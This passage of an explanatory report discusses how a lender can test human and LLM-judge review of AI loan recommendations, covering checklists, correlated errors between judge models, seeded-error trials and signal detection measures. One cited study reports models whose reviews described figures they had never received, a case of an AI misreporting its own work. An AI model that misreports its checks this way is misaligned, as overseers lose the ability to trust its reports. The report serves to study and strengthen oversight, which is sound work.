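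In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, the question about assumptions instead cut the odds of accurate feedback to less than half of the odds with no question. But this analysis exactly reverses the original order of all four groups. It also reports higher accuracy on the drafts with errors, where the unadjusted accuracy was lower. Perhaps the researchers accidentally swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the second analysis would favour the question about assumptions. As published, the results are too inconsistent to support a recommendation.

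An officer who asked about assumptions could still find the error in the loan refusal. Asking what would happen if the coverage calculation were wrong would show that the calculation matters, but not that it was wrong.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents software of the same name that does more of this work for the user. The software divides an AI's reasoning into parts, including its goal, assumptions, inferences and consequences. It searches a report the user supplies for evidence about the claims in these parts, then labels each passage it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory. Clicking on a passage opens the report at that point. If the report contradicts an assumption or offers too little support for it, the software switches the assumption off, and later steps leave it out unless the user switches it back on.

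Thirteen people each made two decisions from documents and wrote a rationale for each, using Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for the other. Raters who did not know which software a person had used gave higher marks to the rationales written with Criticality. With Criticality, participants could also correct the AI's reasoning as it developed instead of waiting for a finished answer.

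This is encouraging for people who have to explain their decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions were right. Chang and colleagues call the decisions better based on ratings of the written rationales, and a well-argued rationale can defend a poor choice. The test was also small, was run by the software's own developers, and did not measure how many known errors people caught or how many false alarms they raised.

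With the loan file, Criticality would expose the mistake only if it listed the assumption that every debt will continue and connected that assumption to the line in the application about repaying the old loan. Whether software can do this reliably is part of a larger question ("Can another AI apply the checklist?").

Chang and colleagues interviewed five professionals before building the software. Four preferred guidance that told them what to do next, and one preferred open questions. A lender's staff might well share the majority's preference, but that wouldn't show which guidance works. Ghosh and colleagues' participants considered the what-if question more helpful than the one about assumptions, although those who answered the what-if question accepted more flawed drafts.

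### Pointing at the errors

Some routines direct the reader's attention to particular words. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary in *Fortune*, describes an experiment by Accenture and MIT with 140 of Accenture's research staff. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using output from ChatGPT. One group saw correct statements, possible errors and omissions highlighted. Another saw only the possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

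People with the full highlighting caught more errors and omissions than those without it, but took longer. Chakraborty judges that highlighting only errors and omissions struck the right balance between accuracy and speed. Afterwards, the three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so highlighting had not made people feel better prepared to review other documents.

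Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and the commentary includes no detection rates or counts of false alarms. The experiment is also about two years old, and current models make different mistakes. Its main limitation, which would remain with any model, is that the highlighting came from a hypothetical tool, so somebody had already worked out where the problems were. A lender needs an officer to find the wrong coverage figure only when it can't reliably highlight that figure itself.

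Highlighting could still be useful where software can find a possible problem but a person has to judge it. For example, software can easily mark every debt that ends within three months and leave the officer to decide whether it belongs in the calculation. The risk is that the officer will read only the marked lines.

### When objecting takes more work

A routine can also change how willing people are to object. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

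The extra work made people object less, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for people who only had to click. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, attitude to AI and time spent.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that people missed, which seems right for most businesses. In the seven tables they scored, four of the suggestions were wrong. A lender's AI should be right much more often than that. When most recommendations are right, discouraging objections can make decisions more accurate overall while letting through more of the few errors that the reviewer is there to catch.

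The same incentive arises when an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave this way, but their experiment used crowdworkers, so it can't show whether they do. They suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another correct it. A small lender may not have enough staff for that, but it can instead require the same work for every file. In the loan checklist, the officer adds up the continuing payments before learning whether the AI's figure passes, so agreeing with the AI saves no effort at that step. The written explanation at the end should also be the same length whether the officer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

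In the same experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also raised more false alarms. The experiment measured attitudes by survey, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, so the result doesn't mean that a lender should recruit sceptics. It does suggest that testing a checklist only on the team that chose the AI system could give misleading results.

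### Giving the reviewer something to look up

Extra thought helps only if it can reveal the error. Beck and colleagues included several kinds of error in their suggestions, and the kind of error affected how often people caught it much more than requiring corrections did. People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the task's rules about which figures count, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

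Only 21% of people accepted one correct suggestion, which took some knowledge of the two standard ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to recognise as correct. The same lack of knowledge can therefore cause both missed errors and false alarms, and a warning to be more suspicious would reduce missed errors but add false alarms.

On average, participants spent 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and 55 seconds on those they got wrong, so they were not simply rushing. Early errors by the AI did not make them more careful either. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong judged the remaining seven about as well as those whose first three were all right.

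These results are also a warning about checklists, because the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. A person can read that a figure must cover the whole company, look at the figure and see nothing wrong with it. A better item might be, "Write down which parts of the company this figure covers. The notes under the table list them." The reviewer then knows where to look and has to find an answer that isn't in the AI's suggestion.

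In the loan case, an officer told to think carefully about coverage will probably repeat the AI's division and get the same answer. Recording a judgment first would help only if the officer thought to leave out the old loan. To answer the checklist item on continuing payments, the officer has to look at the list of debts and can trace a disagreement with the AI to a single line there. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, by contrast, had only their own opinion, the AI's opinion and the same recording to replay.

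That is an argument for specific checks, though none of these experiments tested it directly. Medicine offers some support, since lists of particular diagnoses have done better there than general reminders about bias. The argument also fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only when the reader can verify the answer. But a checklist, like a list of diagnoses, covers only what its designer included.

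Some judgments also can't be checked against a document. An ultrasound scan can show whether an unusual heart sound comes from a faulty valve, but scanning every patient would defeat the purpose of screening by sound. Similarly, a loan officer can test a firm's sales forecast by calling its customers, but not by rereading the file. A checklist can specify when the extra check is worthwhile, such as for loans above a certain size. For smaller loans, it can have the officer record that nobody has verified the forecast, so that later readers don't assume from the completed form that someone did.

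## Can another AI apply the checklist?

Much of the loan checklist consists of looking things up, which software does quickly and without fatigue. A lender could give this work to software in three ways. An ordinary program can check exact rules, such as whether coverage is at least 1.20. An *LLM judge*, meaning a large language model that assesses another model's output, can read the rationale and answer an item. Or an AI system can gather the evidence for an item and leave the answer to the officer.

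The best choice differs from item to item. For the equipment loan, a sensible division might be:

| Item | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right firm and accounting year | Program | The numbers match or they don't. |
| 2. Payments that will continue | AI gathers, officer answers, program divides | Somebody has to interpret what the new loan will repay. |
| 3. Months of trading | Program | The policy sets an exact minimum. |
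| 4. Largest customer's share | Program | The policy ties an exact share to an action. |
| 5. Other grounds the AI gives | LLM judge; unmatched grounds go to the officer | The rationale and the register may word the same ground differently. |
| 6. Grounds the AI left out | AI gathers, officer answers | The file is long, and relevance takes judgment. |
| 7. Action that the surviving grounds require | Program for fixed thresholds, officer for the rest | Some grounds have no exact rule. |
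| 8. Latest postcode test | Program | The log holds the date and result. |

A program can't handle item 2 on its own, because the AI's mistake was in the payments total rather than the division. An AI system can find the line in the application about repaying the old loan and put it beside the list of debts. The officer then decides which payments count. Programs also keep applying an old threshold until somebody updates it.

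### From yes-or-no answers to a score

Research on LLM judges has concentrated on the more ambitious approach of having the model answer the whole checklist. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the early methods, which has three stages.

1. People choose the qualities to assess and divide each into parts. For a summary, fluency might cover formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. The researchers kept this stage for people because models confused one quality with another.
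2. People write a yes-or-no question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A model adds variations and more detailed versions, then filters out questions that overlap or miss the point.
3. The judge answers every question, and the score is the share of yes answers. Fifteen out of 20 gives 0.75.

In the same year, Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, in which one model writes a checklist for each instruction another model has to follow. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit, covers both lists written for a single case and lists shared across many cases. A lender is better off with a shared list drawn from its register, because a list that a model writes from the AI's rationale would probably omit whatever the rationale omits.

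The third stage also needs changing for business decisions. A loan checklist should apply its stop rule instead of scoring the share of yes answers. Suppose the AI refuses a loan to a firm whose true coverage is 1.10 and gives the owner's religion as a second reason. The refusal fails item 5 and passes the other seven, so it scores 0.875, although item 5 should have stopped the review. A share of yes answers is better suited to measuring the quality of a summary, where good grammar can partly make up for poor formatting.

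### Do lists bring models closer to experts?

The 2025 revision of the CheckEval paper compared 12 models' ratings of summaries and conversations with human ratings. On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.32 when the model gave marks on a scale and 0.50 when it used the checklist. Most of the other models also improved, but a few did worse on conversations. No model exceeded 0.55 on summaries. The checklist had a larger effect on agreement among the models, but that doesn't show that they were right, since all 12 could wrongly accept coverage of 1.05.

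*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The study tested six ways of generating checklists with eight judge models. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when judges chose the better of two answers, and in none when they scored a single answer. Scoring a single answer is closer to what a lender does, since a lender checks one rationale at a time.

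The experts' scores in that experiment were unreliable. They correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so even a good checklist could have failed to bring a model's scores closer to theirs. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many items that lowered agreement with the experts looked reasonable to human readers.

Law and finance provide better comparisons because professionals write the criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. Each criterion covers one point, is marked true or false, and carries a weight from −10 to 10. On 101 of the questions, the researchers compared three LLM judges with experts using *kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two judges scored about 0.60 and the third scored 0.54, while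 two experts compared with each other scored 0.59.

Other tests give similar figures. In *LexRubric* (2026), an LLM judge and legal experts gave the same answer on 79% of items. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), LLM judges agreed with financial analysts on 85% of items about research reports, slightly more often than the analysts agreed with each other.

These results are weaker support for automating a loan checklist than they seem. PRBench requires each criterion to contain all the information needed to mark it, so the judge compares an answer with something close to an answer key. Item 5 of the loan checklist is a similar task, but for item 2 the judge would have to work out the right payments total from the file, because nobody has written it down in advance.

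*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that an LLM judge's grades for financial work correlated with an expert's at 0.20 without a marking guide and 0.63 with one. The improvement may be overstated because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the test without the guide. People using the guide reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert, so the judge still fell well short of a trained human grader.

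Who writes the criteria also matters. A review, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that judges in the RubricBench study were about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with criteria written by a model. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without reference to human answers made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. A lender that asks a model to reword its checklist should therefore test the new wording on files for which officers have already completed the checklist.

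### How many known errors do models find?

Agreement with experts is an indirect measure of a reviewer, whose main job is to catch mistakes. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something else in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. For example, one change raised a claimed speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times but left it at 2.25 in the results section.

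Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. They detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against results, tables and figures. The extra instruction was easy to add and clearly helped, but the models still missed almost four in five errors, so their reviews were not reliable enough to serve as a check.

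With the ordinary prompt and only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy gets worse with depth when the tables show it improving. That is troubling for a lender, because mistaking a rising figure for a falling one could reverse a decision.

The models' overall scores were no better at separating weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages for every group were between 7.0 and 8.1. Half of the reviews written from text alone also described figures that the model had never received. A model could likewise report checking a list of debts that was missing from the file. The lender can ask for an exact quotation with each answer and use an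 ordinary program to confirm that the words appear in the document, but this won't show that the quotation answers the question.

An earlier, smaller trial had an even worse result. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of information taken from them. They had planted errors in the table, such as wrong dates and swapped columns, and told the model to compare it carefully with its sources. The model caught 2 of the 39 errors. The researchers had deliberately made little effort to refine their instructions, and the model worked through five documents at a time, so it might have done better on a narrower task.

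Both studies used models well behind the best ones now on sale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral-Large date from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025, and Alharbi didn't test anything stronger. Newer models may catch far more, so the detection rates are a poor estimate of what a lender would get today. They still give a lender reason to measure the rate before relying on a model's checks ("How can an organisation find out whether its checklist works?").

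Neither experiment shows whether it helps to give the model one item at a time. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between asking questions one at a time and in groups, while *Agreement Without Alignment* cites research in which separate requests for each criterion tended to help. A short checklist costs little to run either way, so a lender can try both on old files.

### Showing people the evidence without the verdict

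When an AI system gathers evidence for a person, what it shows them matters a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without it were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote.

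The researchers first divided the sentences between the AI and the raters. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On 280 sentences, that share was 62% or less. The AI was right on about 169 of those, and the raters' majority vote was right on about 200. Using the raters' answers for the 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers chose 62% from among the cut-offs that worked best on the same sentences.

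They then tested nine kinds of help for the raters. On the low-confidence sentences, seeing only the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters with this help scored 64.0% and unaided raters scored 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence as well did not prevent this overreliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments side by side neither helped nor hurt.

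With the quoted evidence, majority votes on the low-confidence sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This supports letting an AI system find the line about the old loan but hiding its opinion of the coverage figure from officers. Officers would still have to look beyond the passages it selects, since a missing document can matter as much as a misleading one.

The benefit faded as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's full output and its confidence. Loan officers may be more like these experienced raters than the beginners, although lending and fact-checking are different jobs. A lender that finds such help useful for new staff should test it again after a few months.

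### When two models agree

Sending only doubtful cases to people works if those cases tend to include the AI's mistakes. In the loan case, they might not. A model that includes the old loan in the payments total may do so in all 50 runs, which would make it appear completely confident. A second model checking the answer may make the same mistake, because both models have read the same file and their developers probably trained them on much of the same text.

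*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. In the loan example, a judge that would also divide by 60,000 will approve the figure of 1.05.

When two judges tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each judge answers 10,000 yes-or-no items and gets 20% wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The middle column below uses that figure.

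| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.21 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,400 | 6,736 | 8,000 |
| They disagree | 3,200 | 2,528 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 400 | 736 | 2,000 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 9.9% | 20% |

If the judges' errors were independent, agreement would cut the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to about 6%. With the measured correlation, the chance is nearly 10%, so agreement still helps, but much less than it appears to. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges they tested, including those from different companies, so choosing the two best models doesn't make their errors independent.

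The mistakes an AI model makes most confidently may be the ones other models are most likely to share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a different kind of model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many of the errors, and a panel of judges was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

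"Error" in that study means disagreement with human raters, who often disagreed among themselves on these questions. The models may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew but the written criteria left out. A lender can address the second cause by writing its conventions down. If its policy doesn't say that a debt the new loan will repay is excluded from the coverage calculation, every model, like a new officer, may read "payments due" literally and include that debt.

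*FinResearchBench II* reports that when its three LLM judges were unanimous, their answer was a good guide to the analysts' labels. The judges disagreed on 616 of 4,052 items, and the human experts were also divided on 60% of those. A second model may therefore be more useful for finding files that need an officer's review than for confirming that others don't.

An officer can also mistake shared evidence for confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system whose evidence partly overlaps. A person who treats the AI's view as entirely new counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. If the person already has nine-tenths of the AI's evidence and gives its view full weight, then by the paper's formula the advice makes the person less accurate unless the AI has at least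 80% as much evidence as the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar penalty, which disappears when the two share no evidence.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT news office article, presents this harm as a key finding. The harm follows from the model's assumptions, but in the paper's experiment, AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82% among 315 people answering questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that people completely ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. People's larger mistake was to give the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But only around a tenth of the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs, so the data are a weak test of what happens when the overlap is large, as it would be for an officer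 who has just read the AI's rationale. The paper also covers only one person working with one AI system, so it can't show how much weight two models' agreement deserves.

A second check is more useful when it draws on different evidence. For the equipment loan, that could be a settlement statement from the old lender showing the balance the new loan has to clear. If the lender has only the original file, it can at least give the second model the documents without the first model's rationale and ask it to total the continuing payments. An officer then reviews the file if the totals differ, but even if they match, both models may have overlooked the same line.

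## How can an organisation find out whether its checklist works?

A lender can't tell from the records it already keeps whether its checklist works. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations have defective reasoning, and officers approve 94.2% of the total and object to the other 580. Officers who checked the files properly might catch 200 of the defects, while officers who picked 580 files at random would catch only about 29, but the approval rate would be the same.

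Completed forms don't show that a checklist works either. Ontario's hospitals reported almost universal use of a surgical checklist, but deaths did not clearly fall. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that auditors who only check for training courses and stop buttons may assume that oversight works. They suggest testing whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To measure that impact, the lender needs files for which it already knows the right answer.

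### Building the test files

The lender starts by having two credit experts review past applications from the original documents, without seeing the AI's rationale. For each application, the experts write down the right action and the grounds for it, then compare answers and settle what they can. Files on which they still disagree should be left out of the scoring, because there is no agreed answer to score an officer against, but the lender should still count them. If the experts disagree on a fifth of the files, the lender probably needs a clearer rule in its credit policy more than it needs a checklist.

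Next, somebody plants known defects, called *seeded errors*, in the material to see whether reviewers catch them. Each checklist item needs several. For the coverage item, the rationale might count a debt that the new loan will repay. For the item on omitted grounds, the rationale might leave out a second reason for refusal. The postcode item is an exception because it depends on a test of the model itself (see "How can reviewers test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation?").

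*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make seeds. The lender can alter a sound AI output, which is quick but may produce mistakes that no model would make. It can also reuse real AI errors that people have corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. A mixture is probably best.

Some seeds should be errors that the checklist doesn't mention, such as a rationale that overlooks a lawsuit. If officers with the checklist catch more of the listed errors but fewer of the others, the list has narrowed their attention. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a similar test of airport screeners, in which half of the prohibited items came from the airport's own training system and the other half were new.

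The lender should prepare a sound and a defective version of each file, and show each officer only one version. Otherwise the defective files might be harder to judge than the sound ones for reasons unrelated to the defects.

### Running the trial

In a hypothetical trial, the lender randomly assigns 20 officers to use the checklist and 20 to work as they normally do. Each officer reviews 40 files, ten of them with seeded errors. The lender randomises officers rather than files because an officer who has used the checklist will remember its questions on the next file. A third group could work without the checklist but spend as long on each file as the checklist group, which would show whether the questions help or officers just benefit from slowing down.

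The participants should be the lender's own staff, because published results may not apply to experienced officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and classified the participants in 20 of them as novices.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Detection | Defective rationales to which the officer objects, naming the actual defect |
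| False alarms | Sound rationales to which the officer objects |
| Productive overrides | Wrong recommendations that the officer rejects |
| Time | Minutes per file, including the sound ones |
| Agreement | Cohen's kappa between officers who review the same version of a file |

The lender has to count detections and productive overrides separately, because the AI can give a defective reason for a correct recommendation, as it did when it reported coverage of 0.97 instead of 1.16. Officers should name the defect, because otherwise someone who objects to everything would be credited with detecting every planted defect.

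*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the fact that two officers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without much thought:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of files on which two officers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the officers review the same 100 files. Both object to 6, both accept 84, and each objects to 5 that the other accepts, so they agree on 90% of the files. Since each objects to 11%, they would by chance both object to about 1.2% and both accept about 79.2%, a total of 80.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.49, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

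A higher kappa among officers with the checklist would show that they apply it consistently, but two officers would also agree if they both copied the coverage figure of 1.05. A very high kappa can also suggest that the labels were not produced independently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, discarded one person's labels because a kappa of 0.99 suggested a near-duplicate.

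### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

Suppose that officers in the trial catch 40% of the defects without the checklist and 60% with it, while their false alarms rise from 4% to 8%. Applied to the lender's 10,000 recommendations, those rates give:

| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, of 500 | 200 | 300 |
| False alarms, of 9,500 | 380 | 760 |
| Files judged correctly, of 10,000 | 9,320 | 9,040 |
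| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With the checklist, officers catch 100 more defects and raise 380 more false alarms. They judge fewer files correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because an officer who approved every file without reading it would judge 9,500 of them correctly.

The last two rows come from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to separate how ready people are to say yes from how well they can tell two things apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In the loan trial, each file leaves the officer with some amount of doubt, and the officer objects when the doubt passes a threshold. Defective files cause more doubt on average, but some sound files cause more doubt than some defective ones.

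*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average doubt for defective files and the average for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the officer can't tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means the officer is reluctant to object, and a negative value means the officer objects readily. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

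$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

$H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 4% becomes −1.75. Without the checklist, d′ is −0.25 + 1.75 = 1.50, and c is half of 0.25 + 1.75, or 1.00. With the checklist, the converted rates are 0.25 and −1.41, which give a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.58.

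So the officers became slightly better at telling defective files from sound ones and much readier to object. If their d′ had stayed at 1.50 while they objected to 8% of sound files, they would have caught about 268 defects. About 68 of the 100 extra catches therefore come from readier objections, which the lender might have got just by asking for them, and only about 32 come from better judgment.

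Even that small improvement is uncertain. With 200 reviews of defective files and 600 of sound ones in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.18 to 0.50, so the trial couldn't show whether officers had become better at telling defective files from sound ones. The interval for the fall in the criterion is 0.26 to 0.60, so the trial would clearly show that they had become more suspicious. Correctly calculated intervals would be wider, because one officer's answers tend to resemble each other.

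Similar shifts have appeared in experiments. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of simulated AI help. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed.

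Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested five AI models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the recommending AI had supposedly checked it, the reviewing models still caught almost every error, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Most of the models had become more likely to flag a recommendation as wrong, not worse at spotting errors, which the accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

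*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d′ is independent of the criterion only if doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of file. A lender can't test this with yes-or-no answers, but could do so by asking officers to rate their doubt on a six-point scale. The formulas also give no usable result when an officer catches ten errors out of ten, because no point on a bell curve corresponds to 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of files, which turns 10/10 into 10.5/11.

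### When are the extra false alarms worth it?

If there were no other costs, accepting 380 more false alarms to avoid 100 missed defects would be worthwhile when a missed defect cost more than 380/100 = 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. But the checklist also takes time. Three extra minutes a file adds 500 hours over 10,000 files.

If resolving a false alarm takes half an hour, the 380 extra ones take 190 hours, bringing the total to 690. Each additional defect caught therefore takes 6.9 hours of staff time, which is worthwhile only if missing a defect costs at least 13.8 times as much as a false alarm. Most of that time comes from spending an extra three minutes on every file, including those with nothing wrong.

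A wrongly refused equipment loan probably costs the lender more than seven hours of an officer's pay, but a correct refusal that quotes the wrong coverage figure might not, unless the applicant complains. The lender should estimate the cost of each type of seeded error and weight it by how often that type occurs in real files, rather than in the trial.

More suspicion doesn't always improve results. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an organisation can calculate the best criterion from the defect rate, d′ and the relative costs. For the officers with the checklist, the standard formula gives 0.58 as the best criterion when a missed defect costs about seven times as much as a false alarm, ignoring review time. If a missed defect costs less than that, the officers object too readily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds that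 when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, a general tendency to accept its advice improves results.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act may encourage providers to design systems whose reviewers reject too much rather than too little.

A lender can keep some of the benefit of suspicion at a lower cost by reviewing in two stages. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to check all their images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Loan officers could likewise object freely, and a senior officer could then re-examine only the 1,060 files they flag.

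### Rare errors and familiar seeds

A quarter of the files in the trial had defects, compared with 5% at work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target. These experiments used images, so the effect may be weaker when people check written reasons. Officers will probably still catch a smaller share of defects at work than in the trial, with or without the checklist.

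A trial with a realistic rate of defects would need many reviews. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 reviews of defective files per group, even if every review is independent. If only 5% of files are defective, that means about 1,900 reviews per group.

An organisation can also seed errors into everyday work, much as airports test their screeners. Software adds a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this helps people find real targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Mixing in 50 extra images that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the other images, and false alarms stayed rare.

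Participants improved mostly at finding the kind of target the researchers had seeded. When they had to find either a T or an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra images. A lender that seeds only coverage errors may therefore train its officers to find mainly those errors.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

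Officers may also learn to recognise seeds. Reusing real AI errors as seeds makes this harder, since an officer can usually spot one only by checking the reasoning. The lender should retire old seeds and compare how often officers catch familiar and new ones. If they catch 80% of the familiar type and 45% of the new type, the 80% is weak evidence of how well they catch real errors. When seeds are used in live cases, software should stop a seeded refusal before it reaches an applicant and give the officer the original recommendation to review.

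Loan repayments can't replace the experts' answers, because the lender doesn't see whether refused firms would have repaid. It can count some mistaken overrides of refusals, but not the refusals that officers should have overridden. Approving a small random sample of refusals close to the coverage floor would provide some of this missing evidence, though some of those loans would default. Even then, a default doesn't prove that an approval was wrong, since a sound firm can lose its main customer the following year.

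Finally, results go out of date when the AI changes. A new model may stop counting old loans but start misreading customer contracts. Before switching, the lender can run the new model on a reserved set of old files, have experts find its errors, and use those errors as new seeds. The same test is needed after a change to the AI's instructions or the credit policy. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that such testing is expensive and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it.

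### Why better AI makes vigilance expensive

A good checklist helps only if the officer wants to use it. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that officers become harder to motivate as AI improves. When the AI is nearly always right, an officer who approves everything is nearly always right too, so paying officers for correct decisions gives them almost no reason to check. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

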